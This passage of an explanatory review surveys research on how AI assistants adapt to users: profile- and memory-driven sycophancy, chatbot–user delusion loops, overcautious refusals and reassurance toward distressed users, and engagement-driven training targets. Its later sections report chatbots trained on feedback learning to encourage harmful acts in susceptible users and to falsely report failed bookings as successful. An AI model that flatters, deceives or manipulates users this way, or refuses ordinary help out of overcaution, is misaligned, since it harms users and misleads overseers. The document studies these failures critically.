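After 1,000 training steps, models trained to favor these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favor the opposite values. The matched rules make this good causal evidence, but the effect is small, and the researchers chose these 20 values because they were likely to encourage agreement. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

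### A profile placed before the question

The third source, information about the user, had the largest measured effect while a model was in use. The Meta team wrote SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages. Each was designed to get an assistant to agree inappropriately with a particular fictional user. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

Placing the matched profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. When the profile described a different fictional user, the rate hardly changed, which suggests that the fit between the profile and the message matters. This control resembles the yoked groups in NASA's trials, who received adaptations meant for someone else.

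The profile had less effect when about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of other conversation separated it from the message. The total increase was then 2.4 points if that conversation was about mathematics, science and coding, and 3.5 points if it involved the same fictional user. Personal conversation without a profile also raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from a different user.

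These comparisons show causation because each model answered the same message with only the preceding text changed. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the messages to provoke agreement, and the users were fictional, so the figures don't measure how often real assistants agree inappropriately.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 38 US college students, who each sent a chatbot about 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

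The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile summarizing those conversations:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
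| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT 5.1's results show that an assistant can receive a user's history without becoming more sycophantic, at least on these dilemmas. Llama's results are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with some contexts and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations.

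The increases with memory profiles are much larger than Meta's average, but the profile may not be the only cause. Jain and colleagues supplied it along with an instruction to personalize the reply, and they suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Testing a profile without the instruction, or the instruction with someone else's profile, would help separate the two effects.

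The studies also differ on the effect of irrelevant text. Meta found that a long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, by 1.5 points. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, unrelated artificial conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Some of what looks like a response to the user may therefore be a response to any long text before the question.

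How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how readily it took the student's side. A matching profile did matter in Meta's study, possibly because the messages there fitted the fictional users, whereas every student's context came with the same ten dilemmas. Knowing someone's personality may matter little if the question has nothing to do with it.

Understanding the user did seem to matter for politics. Students rated how closely policy explanations matched their own views. Explanations written with their conversations as context were rated a closer match when the model had guessed their politics more accurately. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary how much the model understood about a given student. Students who reveal their politics to a chatbot may differ from the others in ways that affect their ratings.

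### When memory intrudes

Memory can also make an answer worse without flattering the user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three kinds of over-personalization: mentioning irrelevant personal details, giving similar answers to different questions, and sycophancy. In one test, the assistant remembers that the user likes cooking and food blogs, and should leave this out when the user asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS.

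In one study, researchers built 1,700 tests around 20 users and tried six models with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered a model's overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop is almost unavoidable, because models lose points for mentioning irrelevant memories, which a model without memory can hardly do. The tests in which users made false factual claims are more informative, since a model can give in to those with or without memory. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting such claims fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

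The researchers also measured attention, the weights that control how much the network draws on each part of the text. After adjusting for length, they found that the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. This fits the idea that memories crowd out the question, but the measurement alone can't show that the extra attention caused the bad answers.

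A memory system can make an assistant over-personalize its answers even when the system is poor at recalling and using facts about the user. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system Mem0 scored 6 out of 100 on a separate test of recalling and using such facts, yet it lowered the over-personalization score (where lower is worse) by 44%. Another system, MEMOS, scored 78 on the recall test and lowered the over-personalization score by 50%.

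Hu and colleagues tried filtering or compressing memories before the model used them. The methods that reduced over-personalization most, by up to 20%, often made recall worse, by up to 8.5%. Others preserved recall but reduced over-personalization by less than 7%. A fixed rule to use fewer memories will lose some that the user wanted the assistant to use, so the system needs to judge which memories are relevant to the current question.

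### Who gets a refusal

The assistant's picture of the user can also affect whether it helps at all. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) took requests from safety benchmarks and added a sentence or two of distress before each one, leaving the request unchanged. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. A reply that offered only reassurance and ignored the question counted as a refusal. A distressed student who asks about induction might similarly get reassurance without an explanation.

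Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Each agent received its tasks with no information about the user, with a short biography of a project coordinator who enjoys movies, or with the same biography plus "I have a mental health condition." The scores below measure how well three of the agents completed harmless tasks, out of 100:

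| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2 | 54.6 | 51.4 |

In all three, the ordinary biography, which mentioned a job and a fondness for movies, accounted for more than half of the drop, so stigma about mental health cannot explain the whole decline. GPT-5 Mini's score hardly changed. Across the models, the mental health disclosure had a modest additional effect that did not always remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

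Both experiments change only the text about the user, so they show that this text affects the outcome, but not how. A model might treat distress as a sign of danger, or an unexpected personal remark might distract it from the task. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that activation patterns for the user's knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs predict which prompts a model will refuse. This suggests that the model refuses because of its picture of the user, but doesn't establish it, since the same alarming words could produce both the pattern and the refusal.

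### What users gain

The clearest measured benefit in these studies is that users don't have to repeat themselves. On the recall test that Hu and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 with MEMOS and 49 with a simpler system that only looked up past text. Better recall would probably help someone who has already told the assistant about a food allergy.

People may also prefer a model that developers have adapted by further training. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized fine-tuning, participants were willing to pay more for either of two fine-tuned models than for one that relied on prompting. The two fine-tuned models hardly differed. Willingness to pay is a better measure of what users like than a researcher's guess, but people may also be willing to pay for flattery.

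Information about the user can sometimes protect other people. In Yildirim's experiment, agents generally completed fewer harmful tasks when they received a biography, and often fewer still after the disclosure. But a short prompt designed to suppress refusals could weaken or cancel this effect. The same caution also made the agents worse at harmless tasks.

None of these experiments measured whether personalization helped anyone learn, or helped a disabled person do something they otherwise couldn't. A fair test of adaptive tutoring would give some students replies adapted to their own state and others replies adapted to a different student's, then examine both groups without the tutor. Comparing an adaptive tutor with no tutor wouldn't show whether the adaptation was what helped, which Honeywell's trials also left unclear.

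## Can a conversation with an assistant become a runaway loop?

The experiments on flattery and memory mostly measured one reply at a time. In a long conversation, each reply also affects what the user writes next, and the assistant then responds to that. Suppose a user suspects that their colleagues are excluding them, and the assistant agrees. The user may then write with more certainty, which gives the assistant more to agree with. This positive feedback could turn a suspicion into a conviction without new evidence.

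Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this process bidirectional belief amplification. Their title refers to a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. To see whether language models could do this, they simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played an office worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch, and whose initial level of paranoia varied. Another copy played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from paranoid to inquisitive. A third rated every message for paranoia.

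In the simulation, paranoid messages from the user predicted paranoid replies (coefficient 0.45), and paranoid replies predicted paranoid messages from the user (0.374). If both coefficients are in rating points, a one-point rise in the user's paranoia would lead to a later rise of about 0.17 points (0.45 × 0.374). This effect alone would shrink with each round, so a runaway loop would need something else to sustain it, such as each speaker's tendency to stay paranoid. The user was a language model instructed to be paranoid, so the simulation can't show how easily a chatbot sways a real person.

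### Nineteen people's chat logs

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many of these people believed that the chatbot was sentient or held mystical, pseudoscientific theories. A language model labeled a message as endorsing a delusion if its writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. It gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages.

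The researchers then fitted a statistical model with four pathways. Delusional messages from the human can influence the chatbot, those from the chatbot can influence the human, and each speaker can influence their own later messages. The model works in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and adding 1 to their logarithm multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A delusional message adds this much to the log-odds that the affected speaker's $n$th message afterwards will be delusional too:

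$$\beta e^{-\lambda n}$$

Here $\beta$ is the starting strength and $\lambda$ sets how fast the influence decays. Its half-life is $\ln 2/\lambda$, counted in turns of the speaker being influenced. For human influence on the chatbot, $\beta$ is 5.68 and $\lambda$ is 1.51. For chatbot influence on the human, they are 1.25 and 0.86. The last three columns below follow from the fitted values:

| Pathway | Starting strength | Half-life in turns | At the first turn | At the third turn | Total over all later turns |
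|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to human | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Human to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 4.0 |

The influence starts at 5.68 but decays to 1.25 by the chatbot's first reply. At that level, it raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21% for a typical participant. A single delusional reply raises the chance that the person's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%.

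By the third turn, the chatbot's influence on the human is larger than the human's influence on the chatbot, although both are tiny. Mehta and colleagues correctly describe the chatbot's influence as longer-lasting, but a single delusional message from the human has more total influence than one from the chatbot (1.6 against 0.9). In the actual logs, the chatbots' average influence on the humans was somewhat higher than the reverse, partly because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages.

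The researchers tested whether the chatbot influenced the human at all by refitting the model without that pathway. The two-way model fitted significantly better. But with so many messages, even a weak influence would have been statistically significant, so the coefficients are a better guide to how strong the influence was.

### Why the chatbot's influence on itself adds up

When a speaker sends another delusional message before the influence of the last one has faded, the two influences add together. The chatbot's influence on itself fades slowly, so it builds up the most. It is 0.95 after one delusional reply and 1.68 after two in a row, and it approaches 4.0 as the run continues.

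With the average coefficients, a chatbot in such a run would have about an 81% chance of endorsing the delusion again, even if the user had said nothing delusional. A person in a similar run would have about a 50% chance with no encouragement from the chatbot, and a 72% chance if the chatbot had also been endorsing the delusion throughout. These cases are extreme, but they show how a chatbot's weak influence on a person could matter when the chatbot keeps repeating the delusion.

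In the logs, the chatbot's self-influence averaged 1.09, while the other three pathways averaged between 0.24 and 0.39. Chatbot self-influence multiplied the odds of a delusion by more than seven for about a quarter of chatbot messages, while human self-influence did so for only 2.8% of human messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

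One likely reason is that a language model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. An experiment in *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) supports this, although it concerns expressed frustration rather than delusions. The researchers gave a model impossible puzzles and kept telling it its answers were wrong. By the fifth turn, about 80% of its replies scored 5 or more for frustration. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with a note saying they had been omitted, the figure was about 14%.

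Training can weaken this effect. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes giving its models real conversations, some about suicide or self-harm, in which older versions of Claude had sometimes responded badly, and having them continue as though the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

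### Would the beliefs have developed anyway?

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a skeptic could accept that the loop model fits the logs and still doubt that chatbots made anyone more delusional. Radio and television have long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Contradicting a delusion often doesn't help, so a more critical chatbot might not have changed the outcome. People who are becoming unwell may also spend more time with a chatbot, in which case the logs would record the illness rather than its cause.

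The two-way model is some evidence against this view, but it shows only that chatbot messages help predict later human messages. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour discussing the user's theory of the universe, their delusional messages will cluster because of the topic. The chatbot's messages could then predict the user's without causing them.

The labels may also exaggerate the connection. The labeling model was given the three messages before each one it labeled, so it might have been more likely to label an ambiguous user message delusional when it followed a delusional reply. Human raters agreed with only 67% of the model's positive labels for users' messages and 75% for chatbots' messages, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

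The participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and from contacts in the media. Ten mainly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. We can't infer from their logs how common such loops are, either in general or with current assistants.

An experiment that encouraged people's delusions would provide stronger evidence, but it would be unethical. Dohnány and colleagues cite milder experiments in which biased AI systems shifted people's judgments and the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies affected people's moods. These findings suggest that chatbots can influence their users, though a change in mood is much less serious than a delusion.

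Mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and the ones that need treatment differ mainly in how much they preoccupy and distress people and how firmly people hold them. A chatbot that keeps returning to an idea could plausibly make it more serious by increasing both preoccupation and conviction, even if the skeptic is right that the person had the idea first.

### How a perfect reasoner could spiral

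In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether only people who reason badly are at risk. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out undecided. In each round, the user states an opinion at random according to their current belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time. The bot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells the user about one of them.

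An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot gives whichever answer best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes up evidence if necessary. The researchers varied $\pi$, the probability that the bot is sycophantic in a given round, and ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value.

With each reply, a user who trusts the bot multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 12 more replies support the false answer than the true one, the odds of the false answer reach $1.5^{12}$, or about 130 to 1. That exceeds the 99% confidence that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

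Fewer than 1% of users got that far with an impartial bot, because the evidence leaned toward the truth, but half did with a bot that was always sycophantic. The sycophantic bot supports whichever opinion the user states. The user mistakes this support for independent evidence and then states the same opinion more often. Even at $\pi = 0.1$, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. A bot that invented evidence at random, whatever the user said, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one.

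Restricting the bot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When the user states the false view, an impartial bot's reply supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot can choose between two facts, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them supports the false view ($1 - 0.6^2$). A user who leans toward the false view will therefore see mostly facts that support it.

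Warning the user helped more. The warned user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies and gradually works out how sycophantic this one is. Spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the flattery was so obvious that the user began to ignore it. A warned user was more likely to spiral with a sycophantic bot that told only the truth than with one that also made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truth is harder to detect.

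The remaining risk for a warned user is small. The rules of probability imply that a perfect reasoner who correctly understands how the bot works can reach 99% confidence in the false answer at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in risk would affect many people if a billion use chatbots. Warnings may also help real people less than they help the simulated user. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of flattery but continued to spiral.

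The simulated user has no source of evidence except the bot, whereas a real person can ask a friend or a doctor. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add outside evidence to a related model. They represent belief as log-odds $H$, where zero means undecided. If the user initially has no preference for either view and gets no outside evidence, belief changes at the rate

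$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r\sinh H$$

The loop gain $a$ is the strength of the assistant's echo multiplied by the strength of the user's response to flattery. The parameter $r$ measures how readily the user changes their mind without the assistant. The function $\sinh H$ is close to $H$ when $H$ is small but grows much faster than $H$ when $H$ is large.

If $a$ is below $2r$, the user drifts back to being undecided. Above that threshold, any leaning, however small, grows until the user settles on one side. With $r = 0.5$, for example, the threshold is 1. A gain of 1.5 takes the user to about 83% confidence in one view, and a gain of 2 to about 90%. Strong enough outside evidence can push the user out of the false view. This might explain how people get stuck and recover, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't estimate $a$ or $r$ from real conversations.

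### Which assistants escalate with vulnerable users?

Researchers can at least test the assistant's half of the loop by having another model play a vulnerable user. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or psychosis, and a potentially harmful goal, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a distorted belief or help with a risky plan.

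The chatbots' behavior became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Mentally healthy simulated users who made the same kinds of request received less concerning replies. This suggests that the risk depends on how the assistant's replies interact with the user's state, and that testing only with average users would miss much of that risk.

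The models differed greatly. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and GPT-5 averaged 3.02, while Grok 4 had the highest average. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. The results may overstate how much ordinary conversations escalate, because the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once it succeeded.

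Assistants may also give in when users keep pressing. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers. When a teenager pushed back against a limit, the chatbots' failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points on requests for help with substance misuse and 11.8 points on requests for a mental health diagnosis. Instructions designed for teenage users reduced these increases to 4.0 and 9.9 points.

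### What happens when people vent

The same kind of loop could occur with ordinary anger or sadness. A user who complains about a friend may want comfort, but an assistant that also agrees that the friend is selfish may leave the user angrier. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) distinguished three parts of a supportive reply: soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing agrees with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame.

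GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people either vented or sought advice. Its replies to venting scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on soothing and 0.31 higher on endorsement than its replies to requests for advice. Adjusting for the posts' length, topic, negative emotion and conflict with other people reduced the difference in endorsement to 0.23. The model therefore seems to endorse people's accounts more when they are venting, although other differences between the posts could still explain part of the gap.

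The researchers tried each set of instructions on the same posts, and the instructions clearly affected the model's responses. Telling it to respond as a close friend or as a therapist increased soothing. The friend version also endorsed more and reframed less than the default. The therapist version endorsed less and reframed more, so an assistant can be warmer without agreeing more.

Ordinary raters detected only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters both identified, and they found the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful. A developer who relied on such ratings would have little reason to prefer the therapist version. But endorsement is hard to judge, and even the two trained raters agreed on it only moderately.

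Endorsement is also sometimes right, since the friend may really have behaved badly. Chi and colleagues found a way distress could escalate, but no evidence that it does, because they studied only first replies and didn't measure how anyone felt afterwards.

### When the assistant is too cautious

An assistant can also react too strongly to signs of distress. In its announcement of *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the previous model could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the earlier model began by assuring them that they weren't broken. OpenAI said the new version would cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

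According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, some users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT treated a request for information as panic, and some canceled their subscriptions. If ChatGPT then mistook an irritated reply for further distress, its attempt to calm the user would create a positive feedback loop, as when a tutor's offers of help humiliate a frustrated student. These complaints show that the mistake happened, but not how often.

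*MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for chatbots acting as counselors, calls one version of this mistake overpathologizing, which means treating a normal emotion as a clinical problem. The most serious form is recommending a psychiatric evaluation on little evidence.

Excessive caution can also harm people who really are distressed. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four models on prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory. The models tended to calm the patient, offer false reassurance or insert crisis resources, which interrupts the treatment. They scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe cases three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness.

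The judges in that study were language models. The right response also depends heavily on the setting, and offering a crisis line in response to the same words might be sensible outside a therapy exercise. Not every model is overcautious in every way. Anthropic reports that its 4.5 models refused no more than 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. But a refusal rate doesn't measure unnecessary reassurance, which was the main complaint about ChatGPT.

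### Do assistants swing between warmth and caution?

No study seems to have measured whether a deployed assistant oscillates, or repeatedly swings between too much warmth and too much caution in response to the user. The closest finding comes from *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which simulated emotionally sensitive conversations. When the simulated user's emotions developed gradually, the assistant tended to cycle through refusals and respond at the wrong intensity. This could be part of an oscillation, or the assistant could be repeating the same refusal.

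Other studies found changes in one direction. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers told three chatbots to be sarcastic and followed them for 100 turns. Two gradually returned to their usual tone, while the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed little. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) found that assistants' emotional alignment with users declined over a conversation and did not recover. In a UX Magazine essay, a user also describes a single switch, complaining that Claude can turn from a partner into a suspicious monitor partway through a long conversation.

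These results don't rule out oscillation. Averages over many conversations can hide it, because one assistant may be swinging toward warmth while another swings toward caution. Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped individual conversations by how the risk changed, and one group showed a rise followed by a recovery. But their conversations lasted at most ten turns, which leaves little room for repeated swings. *Beyond Her* (2026) follows real users of companion apps over a longer period and models changes in their mood and risky behavior together. Such data would be better for finding a cycle.

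Developers seem to overcorrect from one model to the next. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that GPT-4o had been sycophantic, and by March 2026 it was toning down a model that users found preachy. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that the pushback could feel excessive. Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5, which corrected course in only 10% of older conversations that may have been sycophantic, compared with 37% for Haiku.

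A few releases are not enough to establish an oscillation, and the companies had other reasons to change their models. But a developer who adjusts a model's tone and then waits months for complaints is also running a feedback loop with a long delay, and risks overshooting unless each correction is small.

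## Who decides what the assistant adapts towards?

A developer who tones down a model after complaints is correcting towards a target, and so is a tutor that gives a frustrated student a hint. Somebody chose each target, and it may not have been the user. Fairclough points out that people give up some control when they use a "machine with an agenda." They can decide whether to start using it, but after that the system acts on its own estimate of their state.

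### Better inference serves whoever set the target

Fairclough gives the example of a productivity loop that benefits a company's board at its employees' expense. It shows that a system can infer a user's state accurately without serving the user's interests. Suppose sensors detect that a call-center worker is getting tired. A system meant to protect the worker's health would suggest a break, while one meant to increase calls per hour might send easier calls and delay the break until just before the worker's output falls.

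Better user modeling helps users only if the system's target is good for them. More accurate sensors would help both systems meet their targets, but the second would use them to calculate exactly how long it could delay each worker's break. With less accurate sensors, it would sometimes offer a break earlier than its target required, which the worker would probably welcome.

A target can also harm people without anyone intending it. Fairclough notes that a game designed to keep players engaged may leave them tired and short of sleep. Rosalind Picard and Jonathan Klein, early researchers on computers that respond to emotion, worried about software that relieves useful frustration. If a program keeps losing people's work, their frustration gives them a reason to complain or switch to another program. Software that calmed them after every crash would make them feel better, but it could also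 let its maker avoid paying to fix the fault.

According to Fairclough, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, suggested having a person regularly intervene while a machine was learning, to stop it from drifting away from human values. AI companies employ people to check their models, but the companies have to decide how much weight to give those people's judgment against other evidence.

### How a target gets into an assistant

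Several things determine what a chatbot adapts towards, and they can conflict. One is the scores that developers give to replies during training, which make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the criteria the company considers, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these scores shape the model's behavior, so a small change in the weights can change what the chatbot adapts towards without anyone announcing it.

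Product metrics also help determine what the assistant adapts towards. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they give a new model to one random group of users and the existing model to another, then compare a metric to help decide which model to keep. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper's stated goal is to improve engagement "breadth," which reflects how regularly people use the characters, and "depth," which reflects how much users engage with them.

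They trained one model to predict which replies paid raters would find more engaging, then trained the chat model to score well on those predictions. They also trained models to predict users' behavior, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used that prediction to help select example replies for training. This is the fourth target in the table, under which any further message from the student with the unfinished proof counts as success.

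Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public raised both measures in week-long tests, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. The exception, version 12, left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. Its training had optimised too strongly for predicted preferences where the predictions were unreliable. Nie and colleagues responded by limiting how far a new version could outscore the last one. They also assessed safety and how well characters followed their instructions, but none of these measures shows whether people were glad of the extra time they spent.

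Even the choice of signal can be informal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains models on the heart emojis that users add to replies, partly because these reactions track retention and engagement, which the paper treats as measures of satisfaction. It says that choosing such signals "often begins with 'vibes,'" although developers can check the choice later by examining the resulting models.

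The business that deploys a model can also set a target by putting instructions in the model's context. A tutoring company that reports minutes of use to schools could tell its AI tutor to end every answer with another exercise. Instructions work quickly because the model doesn't need retraining. They also matter more as models get better at following them. In Meta's project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The character therefore does what the writer of its instructions wants more reliably, and that writer may not be the person chatting with it.

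Finally, developers write general rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which can forbid a business from turning the assistant against its users. But such rules affect behavior only if training instills them and testing catches failures.

### People preferred the answers that misled them

Ratings would be a safe target if people gave high ratings only to answers that served them well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether this holds for advice about conflicts with other people. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Even when Reddit readers had judged a writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

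They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was either sycophantic and endorsed their actions, or it disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

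In letters to the other person, about 50% of participants apologized or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic ones.

Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgment. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by ratings or intended return visits would choose the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

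The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic, rather than from the sycophantic one making them less so. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct. The evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title is largely what people said they would do after a single interaction.

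The preference for sycophantic replies was modest, and Meta's comparison of preference datasets also found only a weak overall preference for agreement. But repeated training can turn a small, consistent preference into a large change in a model.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

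The problem got through testing because most of the evidence looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the impressions of the testers, who were doing roughly the job that Wiener had proposed.

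After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage, then restored the older version. It said that problems with a model's behavior could now block a release even when the A/B results were good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The heavier weighting should help with flattery that people tire of. It would help much less if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by whether people came back, since participants in the *Science* study said they would return to the chatbot that misled them.

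OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own mistake. Because the update combined several changes, the explanation can't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

### Training that singled out susceptible users

The year before, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on user feedback could lead to worse behavior than general flattery. The researchers used small models as chatbots and simulated the users with another language model. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies as positive or negative, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings.

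In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

Training on the ratings led the chatbot to personalize in this way. It earned the most reward by inferring which kind of user it was talking to and responding in the way that kind of user rated highly, so a more accurate user model would have done more harm in this case.

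The harmful behavior didn't show up in average scores. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't reduce the behavior much, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better but sometimes backfired. In a booking task, the chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

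The descriptions of the susceptible users often hinted that they were gullible, which made these users easier to spot, but Williams and colleagues report that the results held without the hints. A more serious doubt is whether real people give feedback like this.

Later evidence supports parts of the result. The GPT-4o episode suggests that thumbs-up data can make a real product more sycophantic. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that several chatbots responded worse to simulated users with mania or psychosis than to healthy ones. Neither finding shows that a deployed assistant has learned from feedback to single out susceptible users, but the 2024 experiment shows that a company can't rule this out by checking average scores.

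### Why engagement and reflective goals come apart

Even a company that wanted only to benefit its users could make the same mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest wishes someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

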